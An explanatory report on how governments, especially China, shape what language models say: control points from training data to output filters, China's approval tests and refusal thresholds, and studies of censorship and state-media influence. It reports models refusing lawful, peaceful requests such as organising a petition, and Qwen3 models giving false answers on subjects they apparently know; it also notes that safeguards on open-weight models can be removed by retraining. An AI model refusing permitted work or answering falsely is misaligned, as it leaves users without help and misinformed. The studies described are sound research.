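# Government control over what language models say, and ways to build models independent of it

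## How a language model is built and where a government can act on it

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce text in reply to a request. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek around language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI.

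Some governments order companies to keep certain subjects out of their language models' answers. Others influence the answers through contracts, subsidies or private conversations with executives, and a few run their own chatbots. Their stated reasons include national security, public order and preventing discrimination. Critics reply that the same powers let officials decide what the public may learn about the officials themselves.

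Nobody has a good count of how often governments try to influence what chatbots say. In the summer of 2026 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funded to advise it on content moderation, filed freedom of information requests in five countries about official pressure on chatbots. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that the authorities declined every request. It is easier to find out how companies build a model and at which stages, called control points, someone could change what it says.

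### From raw text to a chatbot

A developer begins by collecting text such as web pages, books, news and computer code. The developer decides what to keep, but can only choose from what other people have published and left accessible. A government can therefore act long before a developer starts work, by censoring the web for years until accounts of some events hardly exist in a given language. It can also tell the developer which sources to drop. In a report on its 2025 enforcement campaign, China's internet regulator said that the company Baichuan "stopped using questionable data sources" (quoted in Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

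Pre-training comes next. The model receives a run of tokens (short pieces of text) and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so as to make this sum as small as possible over the whole collection:

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that came next in the text and p is the probability the model gave it. A low probability for that token adds a lot to the sum, so training adjusts the weights to give higher probability to whatever the collection repeats often. The procedure does not check whether a frequent statement is true.

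Whoever holds a model's weights can run and alter the model. For most leading models, the company that trained the model holds the weights, partly because few others can afford to train one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A government could require a licence for training, restrict the export of weights or demand a copy of them.

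After pre-training, the model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, the developer gives it sample requests with good answers, collects people's ratings of competing answers, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. Many of the model's refusals come from this stage. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a thin filter on top, and that the model has already picked up the norms and omissions of its pre-training text. If Lin is right, undoing post-training would not recover a neutral model, because the model was not neutral before it. The developer controls post-training, but a government can influence it by setting rules for acceptable answers and checking the model against them, as China does before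 a public launch.

By the time the public uses the model, its weights no longer change. The operator, who may be the developer or another company that rents the model, starts every conversation with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on tone, subjects and limits. The operator can rewrite these instructions in minutes because they are ordinary sentences, so changing them is an easy way to satisfy an official's informal request. Many operators also let the model search the web, so information the search engine leaves out may also be missing from the answer.

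In many products, the last step is an output filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it. The operator also controls this filter. An operator who faces liability for illegal content can tighten the filter without retraining the model.

The operator of a hosted model keeps the weights and users reach the model over the internet, so a government can either order the operator to change the service or block the service itself at the border. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them after release. Both kinds of model run on chips in data centres. Export controls on chips help determine which countries can train a competing model at all, though they do not change any particular answer.

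### Five ways for a government to intervene

The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, published its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* on 21 October 2025. The brief divides the AI value chain into three layers and looks for five types of government intervention in each. The infrastructure layer covers chips, energy, data centres and hosting. The development layer covers gathering data and training and testing models. The deployment layer covers what happens once a product is in use, including updates.

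| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard governance | Binding laws, regulations and court rulings | China makes companies file a security self-assessment before launch |
| Soft governance | Non-binding standards, guidelines and principles | Singapore offers voluntary testing tools under the name AI Verify |
| Investment | Public money, and private money that the state steers | India funds translation tools for its local languages |
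| Procurement and usage | What the state buys, and its terms for using AI itself | A United States order of July 2025 reserves federal contracts for systems free of "top-down ideological bias" |
| Diffuse and informal interventions | General policies that also affect AI, as well as diplomacy, threats and private pressure | Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias |

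The last row includes jawboning, which is informal pressure by officials on a company to change speech they could not lawfully order it to change. Such pressure is the hardest kind to contest because a telephone call, unlike a published law, leaves little that anyone can read or challenge in court. For this reason, the Initiative finds that informal measures are harder to reconcile with the requirement that restrictions on speech be based on clear, public law.

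The taxonomy sorts instruments, however, and the type of instrument does not determine whether its use is objectionable. The informal category includes both the Missouri threat and the agreement under which leading companies let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before launch. Judging whether each is objectionable requires looking at what the government asked for.

### Viewpoint rules and safety rules

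State imposition is the use of government power to make a model express, favour or withhold particular views or facts, even if a company does the work. Pan and Xu similarly define censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out under compulsion. If a company drops a subject purely for its own reasons, that is not state imposition, although the user may see the same answer.

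A viewpoint rule governs which opinions or accounts of events a model expresses, while a safety rule governs dangerous capabilities or acts, such as help with a cyberattack, whatever the opinion expressed. A simple way to tell them apart is to reverse the politics of the request and see whether the rule still applies. Unlike a ban on "harming the nation's image", a ban on writing malware applies equally to the government's supporters and its opponents.

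*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar but measurable distinction. It calls a refusal "global" if the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and a set of reference models all declined the prompt, and "local" if only R1 did. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and a large share of those 1,156 prompts asked for something harmful under a political heading. Counting refusals alone would therefore have overstated the political censorship.

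Agreement among models is still an imperfect sign of a safety rule. The reference models all came from American companies, and if a government pressured all of those companies to avoid a subject, this method would count the models' silence as a shared norm.

Some rules, such as those against defamation, are hard to place under either heading. A rule that a chatbot must not falsely call a named person a criminal depends on an account of events, so in form it is a viewpoint rule. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists respect for the reputations of others as a permitted ground for restricting speech, and an independent court can examine whether the statement is true. That independent check is missing if the person is a minister and the ministry decides what counts as false.

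Rules about election falsehoods differ in a similar way. A rule against giving a wrong polling date is close to a safety rule, because a wrong date keeps people from voting whichever party they support, but a rule about who won a past election is not. In September 2026 the United States government launched its own chatbot on America.gov. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won in 2020, then stopped commenting on past elections, though it still contradicted some of his other claims. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. Because the government operated the chatbot itself, it would not have needed to persuade a company to change the answers.

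Anti-discrimination duties are perhaps the most awkward. A law that stops a hiring tool from marking down applicants for their race governs an act, but if a regulator extends the same duty to what a chatbot may say about race, it begins to govern opinion. The American purchasing order takes the opposing position and treats certain corrections for bias as ideology. Each side considers its own rule neutral. The Global Network Initiative points out that the order offers no clear way to define bias objectively or to show that a model is free of it.

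The Initiative sets out a test from international human rights law for such cases. A restriction must rest on a clear and public law, serve one of the listed aims, and be the least intrusive means of achieving it. The test puts the burden of justification on the government, but it does not determine whether a rule about election claims is "really" about safety.

### Independent of whom, and at which stage

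A government can act at many points, so independence from it is a matter of degree. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine avoids any order to the operator, but may still get answers that a regulator shaped during post-training. A fully open model, released with its training data and code, lets outsiders inspect the earlier stages too, but the chips it depends on may belong to a state. A claim that a model is independent means little unless it specifies which stage and which government.

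A model free of state control is still controlled by the company that holds its weights. That company usually writes the system prompt and runs the filter, and it has its own commercial and political interests. Naseh and colleagues' term "local" censorship covers the owner's policies as well as a government's, because a refusal alone does not show which one caused it. Users can leave a company more easily than a country, but the cost of training a leading model limits their alternatives.

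Independence also makes models less safe, because the same features that let people get around censorship let them get around safety rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that people can use the models where nobody is monitoring.

### One question, altered at four stages

On 4 June 1989 China's army sent tanks and troops against student-led protesters in and around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands. Chinese authorities suppress public mention of the killings. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* observes that they cannot even list the subject openly as forbidden, because a list would draw attention to it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square.

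The training data may lack a proper account of a subject. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left information about collective protest largely absent from Chinese digital text. A model trained only on such text would give a thin answer or a fluent but invented one, and the user would see no sign that anything was missing. The user could fix this within a single conversation by pasting in a reliable account, but a lasting fix requires further training, which only someone who holds the model's weights can do.

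An outsider will struggle to tell this kind of ignorance from concealment. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist, and either could be the cause. Pan and Xu therefore asked the same questions in English and Chinese. The models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if the Chinese training text had gaps, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Missing text is at most part of the explanation, although the study does not prove that regulation explains the rest.

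Altering a model in post-training trains it not to give certain information but leaves that information in place. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, using 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often gave false answers about subjects such as Tiananmen but occasionally answered correctly, which they could hardly have done without the information. Naseh and colleagues found that, of some 10,000 prompts that triggered R1's local censorship, 97% produced a stock reply favourable to China and only 3% an explicit refusal.

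A model's visible reasoning sometimes contains clues to its training. Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias* gives an example in which R1's reasoning referred to "finetuning knowledge" and listed the 1989 protests first among the subjects to avoid. The model generates that text as it does any other, so the list is evidence of training rather than a copy of an instruction. The developer, or anyone else with the weights and enough skill, can reverse such training, but the user of a hosted model cannot.

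Running a model on a private machine does not by itself remove its refusals either. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 still refused when they ran it locally. Fortune (2025) found that a version running on a laptop willingly answered questions about the massacre. That version was one of the much smaller models DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models to incorporate R1's knowledge. Its weights differ from R1's, so the two findings do not conflict.

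Suppose a model's weights would allow a full answer, but the operator adds a line to the system prompt telling the model not to discuss Chinese political history. The user would probably see the model politely change the subject. The same model would answer normally through another operator. Comparing the two gives an outsider the best evidence of the restriction, because operators don't have to show users their instructions. The operator can undo the change at once by deleting the line.

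A filter is often the easiest alteration to notice. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, asked DeepSeek's chatbot the Tiananmen question in Chinese and in English. Both times an answer began to appear, then stopped and was replaced by "Let's talk about something else." A filter that acts on the question rather than the answer may produce only an error message. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the errors that Qwen3 Max returned for sensitive prompts this way. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found canned replies from the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT, which probably also came from a program outside the model. The operator can switch a filter off, and anyone can avoid an open-weight model's filter by running the weights elsewhere.

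In practice, these alterations occur together. DeepSeek's app combined a model trained to avoid certain topics with a separate filter, and researchers could tell the two apart because the model's weights were public. With closed models, Lin writes, outsiders cannot see the boundary between them.

The way a host stores a model can change its replies. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity had presented as free of Chinese censorship. At full precision, the model answered a question about Tiananmen. With its weights rounded to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, it refused that question and others across ten groups of topics, none of which the full-precision version refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service was running the 8-bit version.

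## China's approval tests for chatbots

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must first test the chatbot's answers, including its political answers, and file the results with the authorities. This requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Measures in July 2023, effective 15 August 2023.

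### The legal duty

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a list of twelve official virtues, including patriotism and harmony, that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012. It also forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. The article does not separate these viewpoint rules from safety rules. The same clause covers terrorism, obscenity, ethnic hatred and "fake and harmful information", and later clauses deal with discrimination, trade secrets and privacy.

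Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of whatever the model writes, so a company can hardly argue that the user asked for it. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the content to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the company labelled it. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and anyone who has committed a crime can be prosecuted.

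Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. The Measures do not define that phrase, but a general-purpose chatbot open to the public is an obvious candidate. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues in *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with the provincial one. An app that calls a model already on the register goes through a separate local registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 apps had registered by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert counts another 48 services in January and February 2026 (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and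 72 more in March and April.

The regulators gave their reasons for the Measures in published answers to reporters, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. They cited Xi Jinping's instruction to value the development of general AI, encourage innovation and guard against risk. They named false information, misuse of personal data, weak data security and discrimination as problems the technology had brought, and presented the Measures as carrying out existing laws. They also promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision and exempted research and in-house use. Most governments would share most of these reasons. The only reason they gave that covers the ban on harming the nation's image is a general appeal to national security and the public interest.

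Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, call the result "censorship by design". Both work at The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University. They object most to vague terms such as "social order" and "social morality", which officials and courts interpret broadly. A company that can't tell what these terms prohibit has good reason to block more than it may need to. They also cite the legal scholar Ge Chen, who argues that the requirement for training data to be true, accurate and objective, read together with the bans on content, obliges companies to leave out whatever the Party considers politically nonconforming.

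### From the duty to a pass mark

The phrase "core socialist values" is too vague to guide engineers, so the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied the detail in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). Its successor is a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing procedure, so a company cannot easily ignore it. Its drafters include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which have to pass the test themselves.

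Before collecting any text, the company takes a random sample from each source, which may be a website, a data seller or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection. Because the rule applies to whole sources, a foreign newspaper that exceeds the limit is excluded entirely, including its sports pages and recipes. Chinese state media should pass easily. The company then filters the remaining text and samples it again. TC260-003 also banned using any information that the Chinese authorities block. The section on data sources in GB/T 45654-2025 does not repeat that ban, though a companion standard covers pre-training data in more detail.

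TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people, such as defamation. The remaining two concern wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information. The standard also tells companies to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but it sets no separate test for any of these.

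For the model itself, the company writes its own exam. One bank holds at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out the 31 risks. A second holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third at least 500 that it should answer. The company must update the first two at least once a month. The thresholds are the same in both documents:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Threshold |
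|---|---|---|
| Each source of training text, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the collection | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
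| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined, not to each one. If a company writes the minimum of 50 questions for each of the eight core-value risks in a bank of 2,000, those 400 questions make up a fifth of the exam. A model could fail half of them and still pass if it answered everything else correctly, so the written rules test political content fairly loosely. The regulator's own checks may well be stricter. According to a Carnegie Endowment report quoted by Pan and Xu, CAC teams focus strongly on politically sensitive queries when they audit models.

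The standard limits how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. These questions must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail. To pass, a model has to discuss the political system without saying anything that harms the nation's image. The easiest way to do both is to train it to give an approved account. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave stock replies far more often than explicit refusals, which fits this incentive but does not prove that the standard caused the pattern.

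GB/T 45654-2025 also specifies that the 90% mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company cannot pass by adding an output filter to an unaltered model. It still needs filtering, because the standard also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and software that detects forbidden input from users.

A company may do the assessment itself or hire someone else. Under TC260-003, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, sign an in-house report. Each provision gets a verdict of "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with supporting evidence. A company that misses a requirement can explain how it plans to meet it later, so a failed item does not automatically end the application.

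In 2026 China added more rules alongside the Measures. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January includes a general clause on monitoring AI risks, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Separate rules for companion chatbots set content requirements and require safety assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert gives 15 July as the date they take effect.

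### Pan and Xu's comparison

Pan and Xu asked nine language models 145 questions about Chinese politics and looked for signs of censorship in the answers. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek were the four Chinese models. The other five were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the rest in 2023. They put each question to almost every model in 100 separate conversations, in both Chinese and English, except for Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

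When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, and remained shorter on average after the researchers removed the refusals.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the best Chinese models had a rate of around 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the foreign ones. The automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so small differences mean little. In one bad answer, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng as one. Another Chinese model described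 internet censorship as lawful management and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

Gaps in the Chinese training text should mainly affect a model's answers in Chinese. But the refusals largely carried over into English, which points to deliberate restrictions added after the model was trained on that text.

The size of the gap between languages does not settle whether missing text is to blame. A model can use in one language what it learned in another, which would shrink a gap caused by missing text. Post-training mainly on Chinese examples would widen the gap even if no text were missing.

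Two further comparisons support the idea that the restriction is deliberate. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be odd if the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was based on a version released before the Measures took effect. However, it also came from a university, which may explain its fewer refusals just as well.

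Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. A stronger test would compare the same model before and after its developer prepared it for approval, but outsiders rarely have both versions.

### Tests of models from 2026

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent Chinese models: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and varied only the names of the cities and the government. The models refused 86.1% of the English requests when the cities were Chinese, 24.0% when they were foreign and 28.5% when they were invented. Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed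 the user to official channels.

General caution cannot explain this, because the same models gave both sets of answers. But four American models showed a weaker version of this pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in other countries. Sensitivity about China is therefore not in itself a sign of Chinese regulation, since a developer anywhere might worry, for instance, about the safety of a user who organises a protest there.

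Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors allowed much criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organise, whatever the posts' politics. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Chinese models, which refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests to express a view. The models even refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government.

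The models also refused 42% of requests to criticise the government that did not involve organising anyone, which is more than one would expect from the social media research. But when the researchers asked them to classify such criticism instead of helping with it, three of the four correctly labelled it as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much because letting something through is worse for them than an unnecessary refusal. The 5% ceiling in the standard ought to discourage that, but the company writes the questions that count towards it.

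When the researchers translated the requests into Chinese, the gap between Chinese and foreign settings shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often avoided helping without openly refusing. They sent the user to official channels or hedged heavily in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% of their English ones. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* calls outright refusal "hard" censorship and this kind of evasion "soft" censorship, much of which a study will miss if it counts only refusals.

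The evidence on Chinese models as a group is weaker. Liu and colleagues also compared how often Chinese and American models refused harmful requests, some political and some not. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 points larger for political requests, but randomly relabelling the models as Chinese or American produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Like Pan and Xu, they do not claim that regulation caused what they found.

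*InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often nineteen models complied with requests involving harmless claims and with requests involving claims critical of China. The critical claims appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the requests involving harmless claims and 18% of those involving critical ones. The compliance rate fell by 55 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3, but by fewer than ten for ten of the nineteen models. Part of Kimi K3's drop came from a filter run by its maker, Moonshot, rather than from the model's own replies. The filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts.

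Filters of this kind also catch requests that have no political purpose. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested twenty models with questions about company reports. DeepSeek's service rejected five questions about the finances of the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Filters at Moonshot and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, flagged a report by the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, which mentions that protests in Hong Kong had disrupted business. Moonshot's filter also blocked six questions about Nintendo for no apparent reason.

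Such cases were rare. The final data contain 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts with Chinese companies' models, and none from any other model. Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when the researchers sent identical requests through another company's service. The restriction on these questions was therefore in Moonshot's service, not in the model's weights.

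### What the rules reach in China and abroad

Inside China, the rules apply to nearly every control point. The 5% limit affects the training text, the test of unprocessed answers affects the weights, and the keyword library affects the filter. TC260-003 also applies to user accounts, requiring companies to take measures such as suspending service after a user enters three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set the number of forbidden inputs that triggers such measures.

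Even a model that runs on the user's device may remain under government control. GB/T 45654-2025 requires companies that supply such models to include a keyword filter on the device, keep logs and update the filter's word list whenever the device goes online.

Foreign models are unlikely to offer a way around these requirements. Under TC260-003, a company that builds its service on another party's model must use one that is on file with the authorities. Article 20 of the Measures lets the CAC call for technical action against foreign services that break the rules. China had already begun to block ChatGPT in February 2023, before the Measures existed.

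The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not require a Chinese company to restrict its answers to users in Brazil. But a company that has trained restrictions into its weights to pass the test would have to pay to produce a second version without them. If it publishes the tested weights, every copy includes the restrictions, as Liu and colleagues point out.

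Researchers have also found evidence inside the models that part of the control is in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that is associated with Chinese government positions. The researchers wrote 30 neutrally worded questions, on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, to measure how that pattern changes the answers. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, R1's restrictions can also pass to other models that developers train on its output. They do not always pass, as the small version that answered Fortune's questions about Tiananmen shows.

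People abroad may encounter these restrictions without knowing they are using a Chinese model. Pan and Xu mention GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen, which raised concerns about censorship for this reason. But the Chinese state cannot make a foreign host keep the restrictions. A host that runs downloaded weights can leave out the maker's filter and try to remove the remaining restrictions through further training, as Perplexity did with R1. Users of the maker's own service get whatever the maker decides to offer outside China.

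## State media in training data

China's approval rules bind only companies that serve the public in mainland China. But models from other countries also learn Chinese from text that Chinese censors and propaganda officials have shaped, and the officials never have to contact the developer. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) tests in six studies whether this text changes the models' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot remove the state's text, retrain the models and compare the results. The studies instead test separate steps between the publication of state media and a chatbot's answers.

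The paper is about state-coordinated media, which is news text that a state writes or tells outlets to publish, including outlets it does not own.

### How much of it the models have seen

The first study looked at CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training multilingual models, which has 189.5 million documents in Chinese. The researchers compared these with two sets of known state text: news articles scripted by the authorities, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. They cut each document into runs of five words, counted the runs, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of counts, a and b:

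cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 0 if the documents share no runs and 1 if they contain the same runs in the same proportions. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. According to the companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the share from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned the Party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee), the match rate reached 24%.

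Most of this text came from the state indirectly, through other pages that reused the wording. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* found that about 12% of matches came from known government or news sites.

The ratio to Wikipedia is high partly because Wikipedia makes up only about 0.04% of the Chinese documents in a raw web crawl. Developers often add Wikipedia separately and repeat it during training, so the ratio in a finished training set may be much lower. The matching rule can also catch pages that quote an official text at length to criticise it. CulturaX is only a stand-in for the companies' own collections.

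The second study looked for signs that commercial models had trained on similar text. The researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of the general Chinese web. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and asked it to continue. A phrase counted as memorised if the normalised edit distance, roughly the share of characters that would have to change to match the real ending, was below 0.4. The five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, had memorised between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a share as for the general ones.

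A model is very unlikely to produce the last ten words of a phrase by chance, so the wording almost certainly appeared in these models' training data, probably many times. The test does not show which sites the wording came from or whether it affected the models' answers on other subjects.

The researchers later repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found higher rates. Some of the increase may come from changes in method listed in *Memorization Evidence*, their page on the rerun. They gave the newer models an extra instruction to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64.

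### What more state text does to a model

Only the third study changed a model's training text, so it gives the best evidence about cause. The researchers chose Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). They continued pre-training one copy on news scripted by the state, another on other news from state-controlled outlets, and a third on general Chinese text from CulturaX. Another model then compared each copy's answers about Chinese politics with those of the original. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

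The model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer in about 80% of comparisons. The researchers give an example in their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

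All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect and general web text the smallest. Extra training on Chinese text therefore cannot explain the whole result. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that the effect also spread to languages in which the researchers had added no text. It was largest in languages with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese, which share some tokens with simplified Chinese.

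The researchers advise caution about the size of the effect, because the text a model is trained on last influences it most. In ordinary pre-training, the same 6,400 articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. The 80% figure is also only a measure of how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers all became slightly more favourable to the government would score higher than one whose answers changed from critical to favourable on half the questions and stayed the same on the rest.

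### The same question in Chinese and English

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can retrain GPT-4o or Claude in this way, so the fourth and fifth studies compared each model's answers in two languages. If state text affects a model's answers, the effect should be strongest in Chinese, the language of most of that text. The researchers wrote 828 questions about leaders, countries and political institutions in six countries and asked each one in both languages. They then translated the answers so that a judge could compare them in one language.

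Osmonbekov reports that, on questions about China, the judging models rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the country 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Nine people also compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that the figure for questions about other countries was 52.8%, which is close to chance. This makes it less likely that the model is simply more polite in Chinese.

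In case their own questions had produced the pattern by accident, the researchers also used 822 political queries that people had typed into ChatGPT in Chinese. The Chinese answer was more favourable nearly 75% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and around 68% of the time for GPT-4o.

These results are consistent with state text being responsible, but they do not establish it. The people who rate answers during post-training may have different preferences in Chinese, or the developer may do less post-training in that language. Many Chinese internet users also support their government and write favourably about it, though censorship makes it hard to know how many would do so without it. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a separate study, points out that a developer's region affects its training data, choice of languages and moderation policies together. Outsiders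 cannot easily separate these influences.

The researchers repeated the comparison with nine newer models and a panel of six judging models. Every model was again more favourable to China in Chinese. *Model Audit* notes that the researchers this time excluded any question that a model had refused in either language, which removed 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original studies, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, so refusals were treated like hostile answers. Excluding them solves that problem but may discard the most sensitive questions.

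DeepSeek V4 Pro had one of the more misleading results. Its Chinese answer was more favourable only 59% of the time, because its English answers already described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". The researchers therefore placed all 18 combinations of model and language on a single scale with a Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking players who have not all met each other. It gives each combination i a score βᵢ such that

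odds that i is more favourable than j = exp(βᵢ − βⱼ)

On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. A small gap between languages can therefore mean that a model leans the same way in both.

### The comparison across countries

For the sixth study, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They did this because a government has much more influence over what people write in a language spoken mostly in its own country, such as Turkmen, than in one spoken in many countries, such as Spanish. The researchers asked 6,051 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking of media freedom.

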